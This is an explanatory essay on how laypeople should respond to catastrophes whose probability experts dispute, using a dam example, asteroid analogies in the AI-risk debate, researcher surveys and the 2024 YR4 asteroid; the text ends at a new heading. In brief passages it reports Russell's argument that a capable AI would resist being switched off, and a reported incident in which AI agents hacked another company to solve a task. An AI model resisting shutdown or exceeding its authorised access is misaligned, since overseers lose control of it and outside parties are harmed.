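# How to respond to a possible catastrophe you cannot evaluate: the asteroid analogy, expert disagreement and the case for disregard

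## The problem: a disputed catastrophe and a person who cannot judge it

Some possible events would do enormous harm, but specialists disagree about how likely they are. Most of the people who would be harmed cannot follow the specialists' reasoning, yet they still have to form a view of the danger and decide what to do. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, deals with what they should believe, and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, deals with what they should do. Writers have argued over both questions in discussing asteroids, particle colliders, the space shuttle and artificial intelligence.

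Two panels of qualified engineers have studied a dam above a town. Panel One estimates a 10% chance that the dam will collapse within ten years, and Panel Two estimates a 0.01% chance. A collapse would cost $10 billion. One resident has read both reports. She understands their conclusions but cannot follow the engineering in either, so she cannot tell which calculation is sound.

Real disputes can be as wide as this one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the investigating commission that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. These figures differ by a factor of a thousand, as the two dam panels' do, but the comparison is loose because the managers' number was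 a target.

### Credence and expected loss

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how probable a person takes something to be. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, also calls it a "degree of belief" or "degree of confidence". Credences have to obey the laws of probability, so someone with a credence of 0.1 that the dam will collapse must have a credence of 0.9 that it will hold. Dawid (2018) explains in *On Individual Risk* that the standard way to give such a number a meaning is through betting, where it describes the odds the person would accept. If the resident adopted Panel One's figure, she would pay up to $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the dam collapses. With Panel Two's figure, she would pay up to one cent.

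How serious a danger is depends on both our credence that it will happen and the size of the harm. The expected loss combines the two by multiplying the probability of the event by the loss it would cause. On Panel One's figure, the expected loss is 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion, and on Panel Two's it is 0.0001 × $10 billion, or $1 million.

Neither sum is an amount the town could actually lose, because ten years from now it will have lost either nothing or $10 billion. The $1 million is an average. If ten thousand towns lay below such dams, and Panel Two were right about all of them, about one dam would fail, and the $10 billion loss spread across all the towns would come to $1 million each. It is fair to ask whether such an average should guide a town with only one dam, and the economist Frank Knight's view on this is discussed below.

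According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), expected loss is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, a usage that goes back to a 1975 study of reactor safety. The word also has older meanings, including the unwanted event itself, its cause and its probability, so "the risk is small" is ambiguous. Panel Two could say it of the dam and mean that a collapse is improbable, while the town treasurer, looking at an expected loss of $1 million, might well disagree.

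### Laypeople, experts and deference

A layperson is someone who cannot assess the technical arguments about the danger in question. The term is relative to a subject, so a member of Panel One may be a layperson about asteroids. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls such a person a novice, who either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to use them in deciding between rival experts. The resident cannot judge the panels' claims against her own beliefs about dams, as an outside engineer could.

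On Goldman's account, an expert has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, knows more about it than the great majority of people, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. He distinguishes being an expert from having the reputation of one. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip similarly distinguishes public status from a reliable record of being right, and sees a dilemma. Status is easy to recognise but does not guarantee that the person deserves trust. A reliable record does warrant trust, but checking it requires an independent way of knowing the truth, and anyone who has one has little need of the expert. The resident can see that both panels have expert status, but not how reliable either is.

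Deference means adopting an expert's credence because it is the expert's, either in full or by moving your own credence towards it. Dawid gives a precise version of full deference. Suppose that a person and an expert start from the same probabilities, but the expert has since observed more. The expert's new probability reflects the extra evidence, so the person should adopt it once she learns it. Had the resident met this condition, she would have moved to 0.1 after reading only Panel One's report, or to 0.0001 after reading only Panel Two's. But she has read both, and Dawid points out that combining several experts' probabilities, known as pooling, is far from straightforward because the result depends on how much information the experts share.

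### Four conditions that people run together

"We don't know whether the dam will collapse" can describe several situations, and they call for different responses. The dam example needs only small changes to fit each of them:

1. *The danger is improbable, and those who study it know that it is.* Thousands of dams of the same type have stood for decades, very few have failed, and both panels arrive at 0.01%.
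2. *The probability is in dispute.* The panels agree on how to estimate the chance of a collapse but read the evidence differently, and they arrive at 10% and 0.01%.
3. *No agreed method of estimation exists.* The dam is the first of its design, and the engineers cannot agree on what would count as evidence for one figure over another.
4. *This person cannot assess the probability, though others can.* The engineers have a sound method and a well-supported answer, and the resident lacks the training to check it.

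Commercial flying is a known but improbable danger. Price very roughly estimates one serious accident per 10 million flights. Worsnip's example of personal inability is a layperson who tries to work out from raw climate data whether human activity is changing the climate, though the same data may be clear to a climatologist.

Personal inability is a fact about one person, whereas the other conditions concern what anyone knows. It can therefore occur alongside any of them, and in the original example it occurs alongside a dispute. People most easily confuse the conditions when they occur together. A resident who can't judge the risk may conclude that nobody can, mistaking a gap in their own education for a gap in engineering. Or someone may hear that one panel has said 0.01% and start calling the collapse a remote possibility, even though the other panel hasn't withdrawn its report.

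Even the *Challenger* engineers, who had designed the part that failed, had, as Price observes, no large statistical trials to draw on. He thinks this is normal in risk management, where probabilities are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgments. In his view, people still have to use such probabilities when they cannot avoid a choice and doing nothing is one of the options.

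### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

The best-known attempt to separate these kinds of not-knowing comes from economics. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for cases where we can measure the probability and "uncertainty" for cases where we cannot. Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, notes that economists and psychologists commonly credit Knight with the distinction.

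Knight wanted to explain business profit, and measurability mattered to him because a business can budget for a measurable loss. A champagne producer who knows what proportion of bottles will burst can treat the loss as a fixed cost, like labour or materials. Nobody can say whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer who covers many buildings can convert the danger into a regular premium. Knight wrote that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". Businesses cannot budget for true uncertainty in this way because they cannot assemble a group of similar cases. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works can estimate the outcome, and even how good his estimate is, but he has no group of sufficiently similar decisions from which to calculate the chance that he is wrong.

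Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* distinguishes three ways to arrive at a probability: calculating it from general principles, as with a perfect die; counting past cases, as with fires; and estimating it with "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight then qualifies the last phrase, since some basis of comparison probably always exists and counting and estimating differ in degree. A dam of a common type is therefore near the "risk" end of his scale, and the first dam of a new design is near the "uncertainty" end. The percentage each panel has printed does not show where its estimate falls on this scale, because a percentage can express either a measurement or a judgment.

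Knight also has an example that fits personal inability. An urn contains red and black balls. One man knows only that both colours are present, while another knows that there are three red balls to every black one. If the first man has to bet, he must act as if the chances were equal, although for the second man the chance of red is 75%. They face the same urn with different information, much as the resident and a competent engineer face the same dam. (It does not follow that the resident should put the chance of collapse at one half. She has two reports, and the man at the urn has none.)

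Knight says that for a single, isolated decision, whether the probability is measurable makes no difference to conduct, because the person expresses her estimate as a fraction and feels towards it as she would towards any other probability. His main reservation is that decisions are seldom isolated, since errors in one tend to offset errors in another over a lifetime. But he makes an exception for a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life, and the resident's case comes close to that. If Knight is right, it matters little to her whether a figure for the dam came from a table of past failures or from an engineer's judgment, so long as she has the same confidence in it.

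Many people do treat the two differently, as a choice problem from Daniel Ellsberg shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people choose a bet on red over a bet on blue, because they know the chance of red is one third. Many also choose a bet on "not red" over a bet on "not blue", because they know the chance of "not red" is two thirds. If r, b and y are a person's credences in the three colours, and she is trying to maximise her expected winnings, the first choice requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. No single set of credences satisfies both.

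Some philosophers conclude that a set of probabilities can represent a state of belief better than one number. The resident's credence might then range from 0.0001 to 0.1, and her expected loss from $1 million to $1 billion. Others suspect that people who choose in Ellsberg's way are guarding against a rigged bet. Some experiments have also found the pattern less common than you might expect from its fame.

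Decision theorists use a slightly altered version of Knight's vocabulary. They speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available, "under uncertainty" when they are unavailable or only partly available, and sometimes "under ignorance" when there is no information about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out that, by this standard, almost every decision outside a casino is made under uncertainty, and treating one as a decision under risk simplifies it.

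### What "disregard" can mean

Someone who says that the resident may disregard the dam could mean that she may give the collapse no credence, that she may give it no attention, or that she may take no action.

Giving the collapse no credence means setting its probability at zero, or so close to zero that the difference never matters. Strict zero is a drastic position. Under the standard rule for learning, a person who observes some evidence E sets her new credence in the collapse to the probability of the collapse and E together, divided by the probability of E. If she began at zero, the numerator is always zero, so no crack in the dam, however long, could raise her credence. A resident who suspends judgment and declines to name any probability has a different attitude, since she has not ruled the collapse out.

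Attention covers what she thinks about and looks into, such as whether she reads the inspection reports or asks what has changed since last year. Action covers what she does because of the danger, like buying insurance, moving house or petitioning the council.

Each kind of disregard can occur without the other two. If the resident is certain the dam will hold, she may still read every report because she writes for the local newspaper, and still buy flood insurance because her mortgage lender requires it. If her credence that it will fail is 5%, she may buy the insurance, pay the premium automatically, and never think about the dam again. She still believes there is a risk and is insured against it, but she no longer pays attention to it. If she accepts Panel One's 10% and follows every inspection closely, she may still do nothing because she cannot afford to move and no insurer will cover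 her.

Two arguments for disregard are common in such disputes. According to the argument from ignorance, the resident may set the danger aside because nobody can tell how likely it is, or at least she cannot. According to the argument from inability, she may set it aside because she can do nothing about it. One common reply, the asteroid analogy, is that people would take seriously an asteroid that might hit the Earth even if they were unsure of its path, so they should take the disputed danger seriously too. The other, the appeal to experts, is that a person who cannot judge a danger herself should take her credence from those who can.

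## The asteroid analogy and what its versions argue

Several writers have applied the asteroid analogy to artificial intelligence, but they were answering different opponents, and a version of the analogy that works against one may not work against another.

### Predictive analogies and consistency arguments

An argument by analogy starts from a source case, about which we have knowledge or a firm opinion, and draws a conclusion about a target case, about which we have neither. The arguer points to features that the cases share and infers that something else true of the source is also true of the target. Suppose that a town lies below a dam, and that another dam in the next valley collapsed after a wet winter. The same company built both dams in the same year from the same clay. A resident of the town might infer that the town's dam would also collapse after a wet winter. The fallen dam is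 her source case, the standing dam is her target case, and the builder, the year and the clay are the shared features.

Her argument is a predictive analogy because it concludes that the target will behave as the source did. It depends on a link between the shared features and the predicted one. The clay is relevant because water can weaken it, but it would be irrelevant if both dams were painted grey. A relevant difference, such as better drains in the town's dam, would weaken the argument.

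A consistency argument concludes instead that someone who accepts a principle in one case must accept it in another. Suppose the resident's neighbour insures his house against fire because, although he thinks a fire is unlikely, he could not afford to rebuild. He turns down flood insurance at the same price because he thinks a flood is unlikely. The resident can reply that his reason for buying fire insurance is an equally good reason to buy flood insurance. She is not predicting that floods behave like fires. He can answer her by cancelling the fire insurance, by denying that this was his reason for buying it, or by showing that the reason does not apply to floods, perhaps because a flood is a thousand times less likely than a fire.

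Consistency arguments have this general form:

1. In the source case, people should act in a certain way.
2. They should do so because of a general principle.
3. The principle also applies to the target case.
4. Therefore, people should act in the same way in the target case.

The source case supports the principle, because we are confident of what we should do there and the principle explains why. It doesn't support the third premise, which is a claim about the target and needs its own evidence. More than one principle can also fit the same verdict, so an opponent may accept the verdict but dispute which principle explains it.

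The asteroid analogy is usually a consistency argument. An asteroid is a rock in orbit and AI is a product that companies are building, but these differences refute the analogy only if they change what people ought to do. Because the argument is about consistency, it also cannot show that AI is dangerous. A predictive analogy might, but this one doesn't use the behaviour of asteroids to predict how AI will behave.

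### Russell's asteroid of 2069

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2016 that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in 2019. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, is concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He takes Ng to be saying that it is too distant to worry about, and asks whether we would wait until 2068 to start work if we detected a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. His argument runs as follows:

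1. If we knew that an asteroid would hit in 2069, we should not wait until 2068 to prepare.
2. This is because the right time to start depends on how long the preparation will take, as well as on when the danger will arrive, and we cannot say in advance how long it will take.
3. Superintelligence may also be decades away, and we cannot say how long it would take to make it safe.
4. Therefore, its distance in time does not by itself excuse delay.

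Under the second premise, the latest safe starting date is the year the danger arrives minus the number of years preparation takes. If the danger arrives in 2069, a ten-year project could start as late as 2059, but a fifty-year project would have had to start by 2019, when Russell's article appeared. Someone who knows when the danger will arrive but not how long preparation takes cannot tell whether the starting date has already passed.

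This is a good answer to anyone whose only reason for waiting is that the danger is far off. It doesn't show how likely the danger is, because Russell assumes that the asteroid is on course to hit. He argues for the danger elsewhere in the article, saying that people cannot specify a machine's objective completely and correctly, and that a very capable machine pursuing the wrong objective would resist being switched off.

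Ng's second point is that nobody is about to move billions of people to Mars, and the asteroid analogy does not address it. Russell replies that Ng's comparison is false because companies and governments already spend heavily on making AI more capable. He proposes a closer comparison, a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

### Hanson's objection

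The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book from which Russell drew the article, objects that Russell "has not made a remotely sufficient case for such a huge ask" (Hanson 2020, *Russell's Human Compatible*), though he does not dispute that preparation can take a long time. Russell wants AI developers to stop building systems that pursue fixed objectives, as most systems now do, and to build systems that infer what people want. Hanson thinks this change would be enormous and expensive, and that we don't yet know even roughly how advanced future systems will be organised. He says engineers have almost always waited until they had fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent particular failures.

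He therefore changes the asteroid analogy. In his view, we have been warned that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us in some way at some future time, and we will know much more about it a decade beforehand. He also compares this to a warning in the year 1500 about nuclear weapons. In such cases, he thinks it is usually best to build up general resources and wait to learn more.

Hanson's objection is partly about the size of the response, and on this point he has found a real gap in Russell's argument. Russell's asteroid would prompt a "worldwide emergency project", which seems right for a certain collision. If the chance of a collision were 1%, building more telescopes might be the sensible first step. Even if Russell has shown that work should start early, he has not shown how much work to do, because that depends on the probability, which his example leaves out.

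The rest of the objection is about timing and again depends on L. If we will understand the problem ten years ahead and can solve it in five, we lose nothing by waiting and may avoid wasting effort on the wrong design, but if the solution takes thirty years, starting ten years ahead is too late. Hanson gives no estimate of L, and Russell's point was that nobody has one.

The comparison with the year 1500 also depends on how distant the danger is, and AI researchers' estimates of that have changed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a series of surveys in which researchers gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined estimate moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 at the end of 2024. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they answered 2098, and those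 who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. Hanson was answering an author who had suggested the danger was about eighty years away. The 2042 date leaves much less time than that to wait and learn, though the 2098 date would leave most of it.

### Tegmark and public denial

*Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film, is about scientists who have a workable plan to deflect an object heading for the Earth and cannot get the public or the government to take it seriously. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, argues that people are responding to superintelligence in the same way. Tegmark, a physicist, goes through a list of common responses and restates each as something that a person might say about the asteroid. The core of the argument is this:

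1. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth, it would be wrong to ignore it because it distracted people from other problems, or because it was valuable.
2. These are bad reasons for ignoring anything that threatens human extinction.
3. People give the same reasons for ignoring superintelligence, which threatens human extinction.
4. Therefore, they are bad reasons for ignoring superintelligence.

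Some of the responses on Tegmark's list accept that the danger exists but object to acting on it. For example, people say that discussing extinction distracts from AI's effects on jobs or privacy, or that superintelligence would be too useful to give up. The asteroid analogy works well against these objections. Few people would refuse to discuss an approaching asteroid because climate change was also urgent.

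Other responses on the list deny the danger itself, and Tegmark restates these as "There is no asteroid" and "The asteroid will stop before hitting us". In the film such people are plainly wrong, because the scientists have seen and tracked the object. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible disputes that there is an asteroid at all, and calling that denial assumes the other side is right. In an interview with TIME, Tegmark recommended the film as an excellent picture of the present, "if the asteroid represents superintelligence". A sceptic could agree with that conditional statement but reject the idea that the asteroid represents superintelligence.

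Tegmark does argue with these sceptics directly, using two arguments about AI that don't depend on the asteroid analogy. He says that intelligence is information processing, and that it doesn't matter whether carbon or silicon atoms do it. He also repeats the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could produce still better ones.

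### When the astronomers disagree

Tegmark's article opens with a different asteroid from the one in the film. Half of all astronomers give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He doesn't say what the other half think, and presumably many of them put the chance lower. If we add that members of the public cannot check the orbit for themselves, the astronomers' dispute is much like the dispute over the dam:

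1. If half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, people who could not check the orbit should still support an attempt to deflect it.
2. This is because laypeople have good reason to support precautions when a large share of the relevant experts think a catastrophe fairly likely, even if other experts disagree.
3. A large share of AI researchers think it fairly likely that AI will cause a catastrophe.
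4. Therefore, laypeople have good reason to support precautions against AI.

Unlike Russell's asteroid, this one might miss. The argument is therefore aimed at people who say they will act once the experts have reached a conclusion, or once they understand the calculations themselves. Under either policy, they could still be waiting when the asteroid hits.

The second premise is less certain than the verdict about the asteroid, however. We would listen to a divided group of astronomers partly because astronomers can calculate orbits and have often been right about them. The principle behind our verdict may therefore be the narrower one that laypeople should listen to a divided profession when it has a proven method for the kind of question in dispute. Dam engineers usually have such a method, although they might lack one for the first dam of a new design. The asteroid analogy doesn't show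 whether AI researchers have one for estimating the chance of human extinction.

### The aeroplane and the survey behind it

The historian Yuval Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made a similar argument about a machine that people build. They opened a *New York Times* essay of March 2023 with a passage that Lohre quotes in *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*. You are boarding an aeroplane, and half the engineers who built it tell you that there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone on it. Would you still board? The essay goes on to a survey in which, it reports, half of more than 700 leading AI researchers gave a chance of 10% or more to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. AI companies, in the essay's words, are racing to "put all of humanity on that plane". The argument is as follows:

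1. If half the engineers who built an aeroplane gave it a 10% chance of crashing, you should not board.
2. This is because people should not take an avoidable risk of death when half of those who made the thing think the risk is that high.
3. Half of those who make AI give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similar.
4. Therefore, humanity should not board, which here means going on as the companies are doing.

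Price roughly estimated that one in 10 million commercial flights has a serious accident, so a 10% chance is a million times the usual risk. Even if the other half of the engineers put the chance at zero, the average estimate would be 5%, and hardly anyone would board at 5% either. When Raskin used the example in a television interview, his host answered "Leave me at the gate!", as *Video Link* records.

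Refusing a flight is easier than deflecting an asteroid, because the passenger can usually take another plane or stay at home and lose little. An asteroid brings no benefits, whereas many people expect large ones from AI, including better medicine. The essay's question leaves out what is at the destination and whether there is another way to get there. Such details can change the answer, since some people would accept a dangerous flight out of a war zone.

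The third premise comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which supports it only in part. AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two large machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 replied, some only partly. The survey sampled published researchers, not the staff of the leading AI companies.

The researchers answered three relevant questions. In one, they supposed that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 14%. Of the respondents, 48% gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

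AI Impacts asked smaller, randomly chosen groups two more specific questions. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and its median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and its median answer was 10%. The published data contain 149 answers to the first question and 162 to the second. The medians are inconsistent, because a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. AI Impacts suggests that the groups may have differed by chance, or that the more detailed scenario may have seemed more likely.

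The essay's claim therefore fits the question about control but not the general one. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, accuses Harari, Harris and Tegmark of repeating something untrue. That seems too harsh, because 48% is nearly half, although that figure is for "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction only as an example. Because the explicit questions about extinction produced similar medians, AI Impacts guesses in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that much of the probability people gave to this category was for extinction-scale disasters.

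Critics also doubt that the people who reply are typical. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that such surveys attract more junior people and people keen to have their voices heard. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations did not mention risk and that respondents hardly ever skipped a question. She adds that in the 2023 survey of 2,778 people, those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people who were already very worried about AI.

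The claim that half of researchers see a 10% chance has better support now than when the essay appeared. Portfolio reports that in the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose to 10%. When the survey team combined three versions of that question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. But the response rate was only 10%, and the team thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. It is therefore still doubtful whether the respondents count as "the engineers who built it".

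Some of those who would count have spoken publicly. Evan Hubinger works on AI safety at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. An engineer who criticises his own company's aeroplane is usually worth hearing, because he has something to lose. However, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. We also can't infer much from one employee about what half of those who would count believe.

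Even with a perfect sample, the two professions' estimates would rest on different evidence. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they break and count past crashes, so a 10% figure from them would be close to what Knight called a measurable risk. The AI researchers were judging the chance of something that has never happened. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges little reason to think such forecasts highly reliable. Grace values them mainly because they refute the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried, and because policy has to be based on someone's guess.

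### The sceptic's reversal

Sceptics can use the asteroid too. Suppose someone announces that an asteroid will wipe out humanity within twelve months, and asks the world to spend 2% of its income on preparations. We would first ask to see the observations and find out who else had tracked the object. If the answer was only that an impact is possible in any given year, we would not spend the money. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) makes the underlying point without an asteroid: being able to imagine something terrible does not mean it will happen.

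This is another consistency argument:

1. If someone predicted an asteroid strike within a year and asked for a costly response, we should first ask for evidence.
2. This is because whoever asks for a costly response to a danger should first give evidence of it.
3. People who warn about AI ask for a costly response without giving comparable evidence.
4. Therefore, we should not agree to the response until they do.

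The sceptic's version conflicts with Tegmark's argument only because the two asteroids come with different information. In Tegmark's version, astronomers have already found the asteroid, while the sceptic's prophet has found nothing. Both verdicts are right, and a person can accept both without knowing which asteroid AI resembles.

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, as saying that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". This shows why the sceptic is not satisfied, since an astronomer who said the same about an asteroid would be pressed to justify the figure.

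But people can set the standard of evidence too high. Nobody can observe a future technology as astronomers observe an asteroid, so a person who insists on that kind of observation will ignore every unprecedented danger until it arrives. (Scott Alexander's example of an approaching alien starship, discussed below, relies on this point.) Other evidence can count. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents at OpenAI, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into another company to solve a problem. This shows that AI systems can pursue a goal by harmful means, which is part of what Russell feared. It falls far short of showing that they will kill everyone, so in the sceptic's terms it is more like a first sighting than a calculated orbit.

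### What each version establishes and what it assumes

| Version | Principle that it supports | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid due in 2069 | Distance in time does not by itself excuse delay | The danger is real, and early work would help |
| "Don't Look Up" | A deadly danger deserves attention even if it competes with other problems or comes from something valuable | The danger is real |
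| Disputed asteroid | Laypeople can have reason to act before experts agree | The experts can estimate this kind of danger, and many of them think it fairly likely |
| Aeroplane | People should refuse an avoidable risk of death if half of those who made the thing think it high | The researchers know AI as engineers know an aeroplane, and refusing costs little |
| Sceptic's reversal | Whoever asks for a costly response owes evidence | The evidence so far is too weak |

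None of these arguments shows from the comparison alone that the danger is credible. The asteroid of 2069 and the one in the film are credible by stipulation. The disputed asteroid and the aeroplane are only as credible as the experts' estimates behind them. The sceptic's prophet has no credibility because the sceptic has given him no evidence.

*The basic argument for AI safety* argues, without the asteroid analogy, that we should not neglect credible near-term risks of human extinction or disempowerment. It counts a risk as credible if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade we will develop a technology we can't be confident of surviving. Few people would reject this principle, and most of the dispute is about whether AI meets the condition. The resident would face the same problem if she adopted a 1% threshold for the dam. Panel One's estimate is ten times the threshold and Panel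 Two's is a hundredth of it, so she would still have to decide how much to believe each panel.

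## How real asteroid risks are judged, and where the comparison fails

In February 2025, real astronomers faced a problem similar to that of the imaginary ones in these arguments when they estimated a 3% chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032. Within a week they had almost ruled out an impact. We can test the asteroid analogy against their methods and the space agencies' response.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

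A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Borzych (2025) uses interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails to reconstruct what happened next. Three centres calculate the chance that a known asteroid will hit the Earth: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS), a European Space Agency (ESA) centre, and an Italian service called NEODyS. All three soon found a chance of about 0.05% that 2024 YR4 would hit on 22 December 2032.

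Astronomers rate asteroid risks on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the asteroid's estimated size. Two or three asteroids reach level 1 each year. CNEOS defines level 3 as a 1% or greater chance of a collision "capable of localized destruction", and adds that new observations will most likely return the asteroid to level 0. The asteroid 2024 YR4, then estimated to be 40 to 90 metres wide, reached level 3 in late January 2025. In 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people. 2024 YR4 was larger and could have devastated a city, but unlike the asteroids in the analogy, it could not have threatened humanity.

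The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-recommended collaboration of observers and modellers, also uses a 1% chance of impact as its threshold for issuing a warning about any asteroid wider than 10 metres. It sent one on 29 January. This was the network's first, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

The estimates kept rising, and on 18 February CNEOS put the chance of impact at 3.1%, ESA at 2.8% and NEODyS at 2.3%. New observations halved ESA's figure the next day, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the chance as 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000.

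The asteroid still had a chance of hitting the Moon. CNEOS raised that probability from 3.8% to 4.3% after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in May 2025. Webb detected it again in February 2026, when it was too faint for any other telescope to detect. NASA (2026) announced on 5 March that the asteroid would pass 21,200 km from the lunar surface, with no chance of an impact.

Russell's asteroid warranted an emergency project, but nobody began to build a spacecraft to deflect 2024 YR4. Astronomers booked time on larger telescopes instead. The asteroid met the agreed guidelines for planning a mission, which are a chance of impact above 1%, a possible impact date within 50 years and a width above 50 metres. But on 5 February the group of space agencies that plans such missions decided that it was too early to recommend one. The asteroid would remain visible until April or May,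 and the agencies expected to lose little time by waiting for more observations.

### Why the odds rose before they vanished

Every measurement of an asteroid's position has a small error, so astronomers cannot know its orbit exactly. For a date years ahead, they can only give a band of possible positions. If we simplify by treating every position in the band as equally likely, the chance of an impact is the share of the band that the Earth covers.

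Suppose the band is 100 parts long and the Earth covers one of them, so the chance of an impact is 1%. New observations shorten the band to 32 parts. If the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or about 3%, even though the asteroid has not changed course and the observations have only ruled out positions away from the Earth. When further observations shorten the band so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

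Astronomers at CNEOS expected the rise. In January, Davide Farnocchia told NASA that the estimate would probably reach 1%, and his colleague Paul Chodas said it could reach 4% or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". This was not a reason to raise the estimate at once, because they also had to allow for a fall. In the example, the shorter band has a 32% chance of still including the Earth, which would raise the estimate to 1 in 32, and a 68% chance of excluding it, which would lower the estimate to zero. Weighted by those chances, the possible new estimates average 0.32 × 1/32, or 0.01, which is the 1% that the astronomers started with.

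A rising impact probability is therefore no reason to expect a further rise. When an estimate goes from 1% to 3%, the new figure already reflects everything astronomers have observed. If the asteroid had been going to hit, the estimate would have risen in the same way at first, but then kept rising until it reached 100%.

### Why a miss does not refute a 3% estimate

The 3% estimate for 2024 YR4 was not wrong just because we now know the asteroid will miss Earth. It meant that if astronomers had the same evidence about each of a hundred asteroids, about three would hit and the rest would miss. The estimate reflected what astronomers could infer from the observations they had. NASA makes a similar point about the chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon, which it last updated because it had better knowledge of the asteroid's future position, not because the asteroid's path had changed.

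The miss doesn't show that the 3% was right, either, because a miss was also likely if the correct figure was 1% or 0.01%. The dam raises the same problem. Panel One gave it a 90% chance of standing for ten years, and Panel Two gave it a 99.99% chance. If it does stand, the evidence favours Panel Two by a factor of only 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, so the resident would learn very little about which panel to believe.

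We would need many such asteroids to check a 3% estimate directly, and in 25 years only two have reached level 3 or above. The other was Apophis, which peaked at 2.7% in 2004. But astronomers can test their method without waiting for an impact, because the same calculations predict where an asteroid will appear in the sky. If asteroids kept appearing outside the predicted range, we would have good reason to distrust the odds.

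### What NASA learned about telling the public

Borzych says journalists often asked why the probability kept changing. He calls the episode "generally a public relations success" and credits accurate information, openness, and a common message from NASA and ESA. ESA advised its partners to state the known facts, avoid speculation, and point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA said less at first because it did not want to dramatise something that would probably come to nothing. ESA published sooner, which gave a few news outlets the mistaken impression that NASA was not engaged. Borzych says releasing too much unverified data can cause alarm, while releasing too little can cause mistrust.

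In the worst error he reports, a newspaper redrew an amateur's fairly accurate map of the line along which the asteroid might land. The new line crossed several other countries, and smaller papers copied it. NASA had decided not to publish a line like this itself, because a map of the Earth leaves out the much larger region of space through which the asteroid could pass safely.

Borzych was working in the NASA office whose response he reviewed, and he judged its communication mainly by the press coverage. His findings are good evidence that most newspapers reported the odds correctly, but they don't show how many readers understood them. The common message was honest only because the centres agreed. If the two dam panels announced a single figure, they would hide their disagreement, which is what the resident most needs to know about.

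### How often large asteroids hit

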